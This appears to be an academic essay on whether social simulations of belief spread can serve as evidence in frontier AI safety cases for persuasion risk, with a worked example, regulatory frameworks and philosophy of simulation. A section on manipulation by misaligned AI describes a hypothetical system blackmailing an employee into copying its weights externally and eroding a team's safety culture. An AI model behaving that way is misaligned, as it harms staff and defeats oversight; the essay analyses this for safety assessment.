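# Social simulation as evidence in frontier AI safety cases for persuasion risk

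## Safety cases, persuasion risk and simulated populations

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use and setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. The practice later spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Since about 2024, AI developers and governments have considered using safety cases before the release of a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability.

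A safety case might have to cover harm from persuasion. A model that talks with millions of people could lead some of them to a false and harmful belief, and those people could pass it on. Nobody can test this on a real country before release, but a developer could use a social simulation, a computer model in which many artificial people interact and the modeller measures what happens to the population. A spread estimate is the simulation's figure for how many people would come to hold a belief or act on it. *MOSAIC* (2025), which presents a simulator of social media, describes simulation as a way to test the societal impact of changes to platform algorithms before deployment. Using simulation to justify the release of an AI model goes further and has little precedent. No developer appears to have published a safety case that relies on a simulated spread estimate. The nearest published work,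 *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), offers a safety-case framework for an AI system that might manipulate people inside the company that built it, a far smaller audience than the public.

### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives state what must be true for the system to count as safe enough, for instance that the yearly risk of some disaster stays under a threshold. The arguments explain why the objectives hold, and evidence such as test results supports the arguments. The scope states the conditions under which the case is valid, such as who has access and what safeguards are in place. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe, so the developer has to convince them that it is safe enough.

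The argument usually has the structure of a tree, with a claim at the top such as "this system poses no unacceptable cyber risk". That claim is too broad to check directly, so *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) breaks it into narrower claims until each is specific enough to check against evidence. It does this mainly through decomposition and substitution. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, and it needs a side-claim that the list of parts is complete. Substitution replaces a claim with one about something similar that is easier to test, and it needs a side-claim that the two things are similar enough. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. Goemans and colleagues want developers to write defeaters into the case themselves.

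For current systems, developers mostly rely on an inability argument, which holds that the system cannot cause the harm even if it tries and every safeguard is switched off. In the cyber template, the developer first describes how harm could occur, such as a non-expert using the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer then picks test tasks that require the same skills, runs the model on them and compares the result with the performance of a cybersecurity apprentice. If the model falls short of the apprentice, the developer infers that it could not give the non-expert an apprentice's abilities in a real attack. The argument depends mostly on this last inference, which treats the test tasks as a substitute for the real world. The inference is at least reasonable to attempt in the cyber case, because the test, like the feared attack, involves working on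 a target, and a tester can observe the outcome.

Feakins and colleagues, writing from within safety engineering, consider this style of argument insufficient. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that a record of test planes not crashing is only one part of the safety case. The problem is worse for persuasion because the developer has no equivalent of the test flight.

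### Why persuasion fits this form badly

For single conversations, developers can no longer rely on the inability argument, which holds that a system is unable to persuade people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. On questions of UK policy, the AI systems moved people's attitudes 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did. Of the people who initially opposed a stance, 48% supported it after talking to an AI. These were ordinary policy positions, and it might be harder to persuade people of a harmful falsehood, but accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasive impact.

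So the claim has to change from "the model cannot persuade" to something like "the model's persuasion will not do serious damage across the country". Harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, would do that damage over months, among millions of people, many of whom might never talk to the model. The conversations in the experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes and involved paid, consenting participants. Using those results to estimate damage across the country requires several quantities that a conversation test does not provide.

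Hackenburg and colleagues note that the size of the audience can matter more for mass persuasion than the skill of the persuader, because exposure tends to vary far more than persuasiveness per exposure. The AI's effect on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers surveyed participants again after five to ten months. Its effect on charitable giving was undetectable after about four and a half months. Repeated conversations might sustain or compound the effect, and AI persuasion might displace persuasion that people would have met anyway, but the researchers leave both possibilities to future work. They also did not track whether participants who changed their minds then persuaded other people.

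Other tests have the same limit. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports on persuasion in conversations between models and people, and between models. Google DeepMind (2026) runs manipulation studies with human participants but cautions that behaviours seen in the laboratory "do not necessarily predict real-world behaviors". A field trial that released a persuasive model in one province and tracked the effects could in principle provide the missing evidence, but it would cause the harm at issue. *Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation* describes real-world study at such a scale as ethically and logistically impractical, and proposes simulation instead.

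### How a simulation produces a spread estimate

Every type of simulation needs some version of the same inputs: a reach (how many people see the message, and how often), an effect per exposure, a network that determines who hears from whom, and a rate of forgetting. In each round of the simulation, some artificial people encounter the belief, some of them adopt it, some holders pass it on and some drop it. After enough rounds, the modeller counts the people who adopted the belief. The spread estimate is the difference between this count and the count from a run without the AI system. The types of simulation differ in how the program determines each artificial person's reaction.

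In an agent-based model, the artificial people follow rules the modeller has written. One rule might give anyone who hears the claim from a contact a 2% chance of adopting it. Many such models borrow their rules from epidemiology, as *Agent-Based Exploration of Recommendation Systems in Misinformation Propagation* (2025) explains. The standard SIR model sorts a population into susceptible, infected and recovered; for a false belief, these are the people still open to it, the people who hold and spread it, and the people who have given it up. Modellers then add preferences, past experience or a recommendation algorithm. In the basic version, each spreader convinces others at rate β and stops spreading at rate γ. The ratio β/γ is the average number of people each spreader convinces while everyone else is still susceptible. *Protecting infrastructure performance from disinformation attacks*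 applies this ratio to disinformation and gives an example in which each targeted user affects 20 others. In that paper, the modellers chose the values of β and γ, and the resulting spread depends directly on them.

In a simulated population, a program prompts a language model with each artificial person's written profile to produce that person's posts, replies and opinions. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) review these systems in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* and find a common design, with modules for memory, reflection or summary, planning, and communication. These systems appeal to persuasion researchers because a language model can respond to the wording of an argument, whereas a fixed 2% chance of being persuaded is the same for a clumsy argument and a brilliant one. A developer could also put the new system's own messages into the simulation.

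*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) simulates persuasion on five small networks taken from Twitter, with 18 to 42 accounts each. The researchers kept only the pattern of connections and replaced each account with a language-model agent. In every run, one agent was instructed to advocate a policy statement, and in half of the 4,400 runs a second agent argued the opposite. Each run had ten rounds. In each round, the advocates posted, the other agents read a limited feed and chose among nine actions, such as commenting, reposting or doing nothing, and then each of them answered a seven-point question about the statement. The researchers computed a belief between 0 and 1 from the probabilities the model gave to the seven answers. They also logged who saw what, and from whom, so they could separate an advocate's own posts from posts that other agents relayed.

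The results show that contagion can be hard to infer from such a run. With two rival advocates, direct exposure was associated with a cumulative shift of 0.16 to 0.32 on the scale, and relayed exposure to the opposing advocate's position with a much smaller shift of 0.015 to 0.053. With a single advocate, the associations were close to zero and changed sign from one language model to another. Yet in the four sparser networks, between 69% and 83% of the agents moved noticeably toward the advocate, and whatever moved them did not track the number of exposures. The researchers intended the study to describe influence among software agents, at a scale typical of such groups, and did not validate the dynamics against human data.

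Forgetting is another input on which simulations and experiments can differ. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) describes a population of 200 artificial people in which the belief sustained itself once established: removing the persuading agents at step 30 left a trajectory statistically equivalent to keeping them active until step 50. In the human experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, about six-sevenths of the effect disappeared within months. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because friends may keep alive a belief that would fade in someone who encountered it once and alone. But a modeller's estimates would differ greatly depending on which source they used for persistence.

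Simulation size is becoming less of an obstacle. The best-known early system had 25 agents, and Taillandier and colleagues list one with more than 10,000. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) reaches a billion by using a small surrogate model that needs less compute in place of the language model. However, Taillandier and colleagues consider precise quantitative prediction from unconstrained language models methodologically unsupported.

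### A running example

In an invented example with invented numbers, a developer wants to release a chatbot in a country of 10 million people. In its safety case, the developer claims that release will lead fewer than 600,000 extra adults to adopt a certain harmful false belief. (Even using a number is open to dispute. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative threshold for their template because, they argue, nobody can yet reliably evaluate a quantitative one.) In the example, conversation tests and forecasts of use have already established that the chatbot will directly persuade 100,000 adults.

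Let R stand for onward transmission, the average number of further people whom each persuaded person persuades. The first 100,000 people persuade 100,000 × R others, who in turn persuade 100,000 × R², and so on. If R is below 1, each generation is smaller than the one before, and the sum settles at a finite total:

total = 100,000 × (1 + R + R² + R³ + …) = 100,000 / (1 − R)

The formula comes from the study of disease. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* (Arinaminpathy and McLean, 2009) gives 1/(1 − R) as the average size of an outbreak that starts from one case when R is below 1. The average is about 1.1 cases at R = 0.1 and ten at R = 0.9. At R = 1 or more, the series has no finite sum, so the formula no longer applies.

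| R | Total who adopt the belief | Claim of fewer than 600,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200,000 | true |
| 0.8 | 500,000 | true |
| 0.9 | 1,000,000 | false |

The claim changes from true to false as R rises past 5/6, or about 0.83. Near that value, a small error in R has a large effect on the total. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.51 adds about 4,000 people, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.81 adds about 26,000. In an epidemic-style model, if each believer convinces 0.04 other people a week for an average of 20 weeks, R is 0.8 and the claim is true. If the average is 22 weeks, R is 0.88, the total is about 833,000, and the claim is false.

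The formula ignores saturation. As a belief spreads, its holders increasingly talk to people who already share it, which lowers the true total. The formula also treats each act of persuasion as independent. *Complex Contagion in Social Networks* (2025) reports a country-scale field experiment, with coupons for a mobile data product, in which signals from several friends amplified one another. If beliefs behave likewise, R would rise as more of a person's friends adopted the belief, and a constant value would understate the spread. Nor does the formula account for messages that backfire. Egorov, Guriev and colleagues (2025) point out in *I'd Be Surprisingly Good for You*, a study of Argentina's 2023 presidential election, that the same message persuades some voters and puts others off, so its net effect depends on which group talks more.

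A more serious difficulty is that nobody appears to have measured R for beliefs that an AI system has instilled. Related effects have been measured. *Compliance Behavior in Networks* (Drago, Mengel and Traxler, 2019) found that when letters were sent to suspected evaders of the television licence fee in Austria, the effect on neighbours who got no letter was about as large as the direct effect. That is a social multiplier of roughly two, which would correspond to R = 0.5 in the formula above. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* estimates that a rainy day in New York City leads to about 1,500 extra negative posts by people there and about 700 by their friends elsewhere. In *Exploring the direct and indirect effects of elite influence on public opinion*, official information shifted participants' opinions, but the information shown to their friends had no statistically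 significant effect. *The COVID-19 social media infodemic* (Cinelli, Quattrociocchi and colleagues, 2020) fitted reproduction numbers to the spread of pandemic content on five platforms, but it measured engagement, and people also post about things they do not believe.

The Austrian figure is well below 0.83, but that is not enough to reassure a developer. Paying a licence fee because the neighbours have started to pay is very different from adopting a false belief, and the beliefs a persuasive chatbot spreads may pass between people more readily than tax compliance does.

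A simulation will still produce a value for R. In an agent-based model, the modeller supplies R, either directly or through rates such as β and γ, while in a simulated population, R emerges from how a language model happens to play people. Suppose the developer's simulation gives R = 0.7, and therefore a total of about 333,000, well under the limit. How can the developer use that number in the safety case?

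## The claims about persuasion that a safety case must support

A simulated R of 0.7 supports, at most, one step of the developer's argument. The fear of mass persuasion combines four claims, and each needs different evidence:

- The effect claim: the chatbot can change the belief of a person who talks to it.
- The comparison claim: it does this more than existing means of persuasion, such as canvassers, advertisements and websites.
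- The spread claim: the people it persuades pass the belief on through the population.
- The severity claim: this many believers would cause severe harm.

The developer wants to show that at least one of these claims is false, or that the quantities behind them are small enough. The inability argument is attractive where it works, because if the chatbot could not change anyone's mind, the other claims would not matter. Refuting the spread claim achieves less, because the people the chatbot persuades directly would still hold the belief. In the running example, there are 100,000 such adults. If a more popular chatbot directly persuaded 700,000, the total would exceed the limit of 600,000 even if nobody passed the belief on (R = 0).

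| Claim | Where it appears in the running example | Evidence that bears on it directly |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | 100,000 adults directly persuaded | Experiments with human participants, combined with figures on use |
| Comparison | The word "extra" in "extra adults" | Experiments against human persuaders or other controls, and data on what the chatbot displaces |
| Spread | R = 0.7 | Measurements of onward transmission or, without them, simulation |
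| Severity | The limit of 600,000 | Studies of what believers go on to do, and past cases of similar harm |

Simulation is directly relevant only to the spread claim. A simulated population also provides an estimate of how often the chatbot changes a mind, but that estimate describes how a language model behaves when it plays a person, and a developer can measure the same effect on real people. The spread estimate comes from comparing runs with and without the chatbot. The modeller decides what the simulated people read and hear in the run without it, so the estimate supports the comparison claim only to the extent that the modeller knows what persuasion people already encounter.

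On severity, a simulation can show how fast a belief spreads and in which groups, but it counts believers, and the harm depends on what they do. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work showing that AI's effects on people's attitudes and on their behaviour can be uncorrelated. In the running example, the simulation would give the same estimate of 333,000 believers whether 1% of them acted on the belief (about 3,300 people) or 10% did (about 33,000). The limit of 600,000 is itself a judgement about severity, which the developer has to defend with evidence from outside the simulation.

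### The European Code of Practice

The European Union expects developers of the most capable models to make an argument about this risk. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes how they can comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Developers may comply another way, and enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

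Every developer that signs the Code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code defines manipulation to include targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". These two targets call for different arguments. A false belief has to reach many people before it damages a whole country, so an argument about large populations needs some account of how beliefs spread. An argument about decision-makers may not, because a conversation with a finance minister could do severe harm even if the minister never repeats it to anyone.

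The definition concentrates on the model's capabilities, particularly in multi-turn conversations and where people cannot reasonably detect the influence. It does not mention people passing a belief on to each other. But elsewhere the Code lists features that contribute to a systemic risk, including dependence on the model's reach and the potential to set off chain reactions, and a belief that spreads from person to person has both. EPD (2025), a European organisation that promotes democracy, welcomes the Code's reference to manipulation but considers the wording too vague to capture the risks to elections and civic participation.

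A signatory to the Code starts by writing scenarios in which the harm could occur. It then models the pathways to the harm, estimates the harm's probability and severity, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The estimate can be a number or a rating such as "moderate". The Code lists simulations among its example evaluation methods, along with question sets, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. So a developer may submit a simulation if it meets the Code's quality rules for evaluations.

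Signatories use risk tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, they must define these tiers by the model's capabilities and may add other metrics, such as risk estimates. If tiers are unsuitable for a risk, a signatory can use different criteria, unless it is one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. Manipulation is one of those four, so a developer can add a spread estimate to a capability tier for manipulation but cannot replace the tier with it.

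This restriction seems sensible because R depends on the population as well as the model. The same chatbot could produce an R of 0.5 in a country where people keep its answers to themselves and 0.9 in a country where they share them in group chats. The Code also requires tiers to be measurable, and it is doubtful whether a spread estimate counts as a measurement if nobody can compare it with an observation.

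The signatory must then leave a safety margin for uncertainty about the model, the assessment and the safeguards. The Code mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments as one consideration, but there appears to be no such record for simulated estimates of AI persuasion, so the developer has little basis for choosing a margin. In the running example, the total of 333,000 could rise by 80% before it reached 600,000, but a rise of only 19% in R, from 0.7 to about 0.83, would cause that increase. The developer should therefore state the margin in terms of R as well as the number of people.

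Under Measure 7.2, the signatory must give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification of why the risk is acceptable and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Together, these come close to a safety case that includes its defeaters.

For persuasion, the number of users is an obvious condition to include. Suppose a messaging app adopted the chatbot, and the number of people the chatbot directly persuades doubled to 200,000. The total would rise to about 667,000, above the limit, even if R stayed the same. The developer could notice this from its own usage figures. A rise in R would be much harder to notice, because it would happen in conversations between people, which the developer cannot see.

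The signatory also has to revise its justification when something seriously undermines it. The Code's examples include a change in the model's capabilities, a serious incident and a development that weakens an evaluation's external validity, meaning how well its results apply outside the test. If a field study found a value for onward transmission far from the simulated one, the signatory would have to revise a justification that relied on the simulation.

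### Google DeepMind's threshold

Developers also set their own thresholds. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced one for harmful manipulation in September 2025. The April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) still labels the threshold exploratory and describes research on severe harm from manipulation as nascent. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in identified high-stakes contexts over the course of interactions with it, and if additional harm on a severe scale could reasonably be expected. For misuse risks, "additional" means relative to a baseline without generative AI.

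This definition contains the effect, comparison and severity claims. The spread claim is missing, or perhaps assumed. The definition covers interactions between the model and its users, but harm on a severe scale could depend on people who never use the model. A developer that wanted to apply the threshold to a whole country would have to supply its own claim about spread.

In its framework, Google DeepMind recommends a lower level of protection against theft for a manipulative model than for one that can automate AI research. This is partly because it expects the harm to develop more slowly and society to be able to defend itself against large-scale misuse. These claims about populations may well be correct, but tests of single conversations cannot support them, and the framework does not estimate how slowly the harm would develop or how well the defences would work.

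The framework also determines when a developer would need a spread estimate. If a model reaches no threshold, Google DeepMind considers the risk acceptable without a safety case. If it reaches the manipulation threshold, the company requires a safety case before general external release, and reviewers consider the scale of the deployment and the safeguards. A spread estimate would be most useful at that point, after the company had accepted the effect claim.

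By contrast, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, its equivalent set of thresholds, in April 2025. It chose to handle the risk through its usage rules and investigations of misuse.

### What experiments with people have measured

Experiments provide good evidence on the effect claim. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind studies of Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100 on a public policy, how to divide money between two investment funds, or which of two food supplements to choose. Some then discussed the topic with the model for at least five turns, while a control group read cards that favoured one side.

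The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in every conversation. In one condition they also told it to use particular manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and in the other they told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. Afterwards, participants could act on their opinion, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

The effects depended heavily on the topic. In finance, people who had talked to the model were more likely than those who had read the cards to change sides and to stake their bonus on their investment plan. On public policy, they were more likely to strengthen their opinion and sign a petition, but donations did not differ significantly. On health, the model changed more minds than the cards did only when the researchers had told it to manipulate. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) concludes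 that success in one domain does not predict success in another.

Results also varied by country, with significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States. A modeller would therefore need a good reason to use an effect measured in one country, or on one topic, in a simulation of another.

Counting manipulative tactics is a poor substitute for measuring whether people change their minds, although it is easier. In the policy conversations, the model used at least one tactic in 30.3% of its replies when the researchers had asked it to, and in 8.8% when they had not. Yet Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of tactics did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

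The researchers kept the stakes low because causing real harm would be unethical. They reason that small harms to individuals may add up to large-scale harm in society, so they use the small harms as an indicator of that risk. Linking the two would require an estimate of how far a falsehood spreads. The studies could hardly have supplied one, since each ended with a debriefing. An ethical experiment on a harmful falsehood has to correct it at the end, which would stop the spread that a developer needs to measure.

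The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that researches the risks of advanced AI, has run larger experiments. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes three, with more than 76,000 participants, in which 19 models argued for 707 political positions. Personalising the messages, which the European Code singles out as a danger, added less than one percentage point to their effect. Instructing the models to emphasise facts and evidence helped more, making them 27% more persuasive than they were with a basic instruction to be persuasive.

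Training had an even greater effect. The researchers trained a small open-source model on examples of successful persuasion, which made it at least as persuasive as much larger frontier models. Two versions of one frontier model, released seven months apart, also differed in persuasiveness by more than the researchers' statistical models would predict from a hundredfold increase in the computing power used for initial training. So a developer's evidence on the effect claim can go out of date quickly. If the developer retrains the chatbot, it has to measure the 100,000 in the running example again, even if the model is no larger than before.

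The June 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a collaboration that included AISI, provides the strongest evidence on the comparison claim. As well as the elite debaters, the AI systems beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 percentage points, the top performers in a persuasion tournament by 5.6 and professional canvassers by 5.9. The debaters still trailed by 4.1 points after about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. In a separate test with real money, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation out of a £1 bonus by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for the canvassers.

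The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Without the limits, it wrote 294 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, compared with about 12 under the limits. The researchers infer that the AI wins largely because it delivers more information, which suggests that the comparison claim is weaker for channels that allow only short, slow messages.

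A person who passes on the chatbot's argument writes or talks at human speed, so a modeller simulating spread should not assume that onward persuasion works as well as the original conversation. Ordinary members of the public moved attitudes by 4.7 points, compared with about 12.9 for the AI. If the developer had obtained R = 0.7 by using the AI's effect at every step, and R is proportional to the effect of each conversation, using the human effect instead would reduce R to about 0.26 and the total from 333,000 to about 134,000.

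That correction could also be wrong. The human persuaders in the experiment were strangers to their audience, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that existing relationships can make messages unusually effective. The persuaders were also paid to persuade, whereas someone who has just changed their mind may not bother to tell anyone. The experiment cannot show which of these differences matters more.

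Even the number of people directly persuaded cannot be worked out from these results, because the experiments report an average change in attitude. An average rise of 12.9 points on a 100-point scale could mean that everyone moved by 12.9 points, in which case few people may have crossed from disbelief to belief. It could also mean that about one person in eight moved from one end of the scale to the other while the rest did not move. A simulation would start with far more believers in the second case. The developer also needs to know how many people will have such conversations, and AISI considers it unclear to what extent people would have them outside a paid survey.

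All these experiments measured the participants' own beliefs and actions. To estimate R, researchers would need to know how many people each participant told, how many of those people came to agree, and how long the participants kept bringing up the subject. A follow-up survey could ask about some of this, at least for the ordinary policy positions AISI used, where there is no harmful falsehood to correct. The participants' friends would also have to take part, since a participant may not know whether a friend really changed their mind.

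### When the targets are few

R is irrelevant to some kinds of manipulation. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* covers the case of an AI system that targets the staff of the company that built it. Such a system might blackmail an employee into copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an outside server. The system needs only one employee to give in, and the harm does not depend on whether that employee persuades anyone else.

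The inability argument for this setting resembles the one for cyber attacks but uses manipulation benchmarks as the test tasks. The company can also argue that the model lacks an ability that manipulation requires, such as strategic planning, awareness of its own situation or an understanding of other people's minds.

The key quantity is p, the probability that an attempt to manipulate one employee succeeds. If the system tries to manipulate 200 employees and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which is 87% if p is 1% and 18% if p is 0.1%. The company should therefore put its effort into measuring p and testing whether the attempts are independent, as a model of how employees talk to each other would add very little.

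*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* also describes an exception, a slower attack in which the system gradually changes a team's culture until its members see safety precautions as an obstacle. Here the employees would influence one another, and something like R would matter. But a company can interview a few hundred employees and read the messages the system sends them, so it has much less reason to rely on a simulation than a developer reasoning about 10 million strangers.

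The researchers thought that inability arguments would be sufficient for the systems available at the time, because those systems were unlikely to be capable of advanced manipulation attacks. The results of Hackenburg and colleagues make this view harder to defend, although persuading a volunteer about government policy is very different from persuading a trained employee to commit theft. If the inability argument fails, the safety case needs better evidence about p or stronger safeguards around the staff.

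The same applies to the high-stakes decision-makers in the European Code. A developer that assessed manipulation only with simulated populations would have no evidence about whether its model could mislead an individual minister.

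## The roles a simulation can play in the argument

A developer whose simulation gives R = 0.7 and a total of 333,000 still has to decide where to put those numbers in the safety case. Reviewers check whether the evidence is sound and whether each inference follows from its supporting claims, but they may skim background information. If the simulation is presented as background, much of the argument can depend on results that no one has checked.

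### Where a simulation could go

Developers usually draw a safety case as a diagram in one of two notations. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, and its rules appear in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). Claims-arguments-evidence (CAE), which Goemans and colleagues used for their cyber template, has fewer symbols. Across the two notations, a simulation can fill five roles: evidence, inference step, assumption, context and source of defeaters.

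In GSN, evidence sits at the end of a branch, and a developer who draws an arrow from a claim to an item of evidence is asserting that the evidence is sufficient to establish the claim. In the running example, the developer would draw "simulation report: 333,000" directly beneath "fewer than 600,000 extra adults will adopt the belief". A reviewer who doubted that the report was sufficient would find nothing beneath it to examine.

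An inference step connects a claim to narrower claims below it. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) lists five building blocks for an argument: incorporating evidence, decomposition, substitution, concretion (making a vague claim precise) and calculation. A spread simulation fits calculation, because it works out a total from the number of people directly persuaded and the rules for passing a belief on. The claims about those inputs then appear in the diagram, and each needs its own support.

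The developer could also write "R is at most 0.7" as an assumption, which in GSN is a statement deliberately left unsubstantiated. This is honest, but the diagram would look the same if the developer had guessed the number, so the simulation would add nothing. Adelard, a British safety consultancy, suggests using explicit assumptions to indicate uncertainty, or where another party will deal with part of a claim. An assumption would therefore suit a developer waiting for someone else's field study.

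Context specifies what a claim means or how far it extends. In the running example, it might state that "adopting the belief" means agreeing with a particular sentence in a survey, and that "the country" has 10 million people. The name and version of the simulator could appear as context for the calculation. The total of 333,000 would not count as context, because readers can understand the claim without it.

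Finally, a simulation can produce defeaters. The German research institute fortiss publishes a machine-readable version of GSN in which a defeater can challenge any element of the diagram, including context and assumptions. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish undercutting defeaters, which show that the support for a claim is inadequate, from rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that the claim is false. Suppose the developer reruns the simulation with large group chats, and R rises to 0.9 and the total to 1,000,000. This result undercuts the claim because it shows that the developer has not yet dealt with group chats, but it gives no strong reason to expect a million believers.

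### Evidence or argument?

Developers will be most tempted to use the simulation as evidence, and this is also the most disputed of the five roles. The case against it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Evidence must add grounds for a claim beyond what the argument already assumes.
2. A simulation's assumptions, inputs and computation fix its output.
3. So the output supports a claim no better than they do.

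The reasoning comes from the philosophy of science. Beisbart (2012), in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, argues that computer simulations are arguments. Beisbart and Norton (2012), in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, extend this view to simulations that use random numbers. They distinguish discovery, which requires contact with the thing studied through observation or experiment, from inference, which transforms what people already know. A simulation has no contact with its subject, so it can return knowledge of the world only if somebody put that knowledge in.

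Beisbart and Norton argue that this holds even when a simulation uses random numbers. Spread simulations use them constantly, for instance to decide whether an artificial person with a 2% chance of adopting a belief does so, and nobody knows the outcome in advance. But the method works, they argue, only because chance averages out. Their example is adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000. Adding up a random sample of 10,000 of them and scaling up the result is still only arithmetic, and it will probably give a total within 1.15% of the correct one.

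They also show how to write a simulation out as an argument. For the running example, the argument would go roughly as follows:

- At the start, 100,000 adults hold the belief.
- Given the state of the population in one round, the rules determine the probabilities for the next. (The argument uses this premise once per round.)
- So, in this run, a certain number of adults have adopted the belief by the end.
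- The average over many runs is very probably close to the total that the rules imply.

The last line shows only that the computation is accurate. The information about the real country is in the starting number and the rules. If the rules are wrong, extra runs give a more precise estimate of what those wrong rules imply.

A simulation's support for a claim is sometimes circular. Suppose a modeller assumes that each believer convinces 0.035 people a week for 20 weeks, which makes R = 0.7. If the developer then cites the simulation as evidence that R is 0.7, the claim is supported only by the modeller's assumption. GSN forbids such loops, including indirect ones.

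Defenders of simulation have two good replies. The first is that working out consequences produces knowledge, which Beisbart and Norton accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* describes Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, in which artificial people on a chessboard moved house if too few of their neighbours belonged to their own group. Even a mild preference for similar neighbours produced full segregation. Schelling's rules implied this result, but few people would have predicted it from the rules alone. A developer might likewise know every rule in a model of how beliefs spread and still not see that the total will exceed the limit if people remember a belief for two more weeks.

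The other reply concerns reliability. In a passage quoted by the encyclopedia, Winsberg (2003), in *Simulated Experiments*, points out that successful simulation studies rely on calculating techniques that theory alone cannot justify, and that researchers put much effort and expertise into deciding which results to trust. A tested record can help them decide. If a simulator had correctly forecast the spread of 20 earlier beliefs, a developer could reasonably trust its next forecast without being able to defend every rule, much as people trust a weather forecast. The record would support the output better than anyone could support the individual assumptions, so it would be too strict to conclude that the output has no more support than the assumptions. But the evidence would then be the comparison between the 20 forecasts and what happened, and the developer should put that comparison at the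 end of the branch.

*Computer simulation through an error-statistical lens* (Parker, 2008) uses the philosopher Deborah Mayo's account of evidence to assess simulation results. On this account, data are good evidence for a hypothesis if the hypothesis has passed a test that it would probably have failed if it were false. In the running example, the question is whether the simulation would probably have given a total above 600,000 if the true total were going to be above 600,000.

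Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a similar check. They want evidence to discriminate between a claim and its negation, and one of the measures they discuss is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose a simulation would give a total under the limit 80% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The measure is then 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1. But if the modeller took R from a study of tax compliance, the simulation would give the same total whatever the truth about the chatbot. The two probabilities would be equal, and the measure would be zero. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on these probabilities and prefer ratings such as low, medium and high, which would be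 enough to expose this problem.

The same check limits what a track record can do. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a tool that judges test results and that engineers had validated on the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed since then, the validation doesn't show how the tool handles the changed ones. A simulator with a good record on ordinary rumours would have the same weakness if beliefs from a chatbot spread differently.

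Safety engineers define evidence more loosely than the philosophers do. The example of evidence in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's standard is a fault tree, a diagram for working out how component failures could combine into a hazard. Goemans and colleagues accept mathematical proofs as evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby are stricter and require evidence to point to an observation or experiment in the world. So a developer who draws a spread simulation as evidence breaks no rule of GSN. A spread simulation is weaker evidence than a fault tree, however, because engineers can often use recorded failure rates for the components, and nobody has recorded R for a chatbot's beliefs.

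Simulated populations complicate the debate. Beisbart and Norton argue that a simulation is not an experiment on its source of random numbers, partly because replacing dice with a Geiger counter would give much the same result. Replacing the language model can change the result considerably, as it did in *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks*. Running a simulated population therefore reveals something that nobody put in as an assumption, but what it reveals is a fact about the language model.

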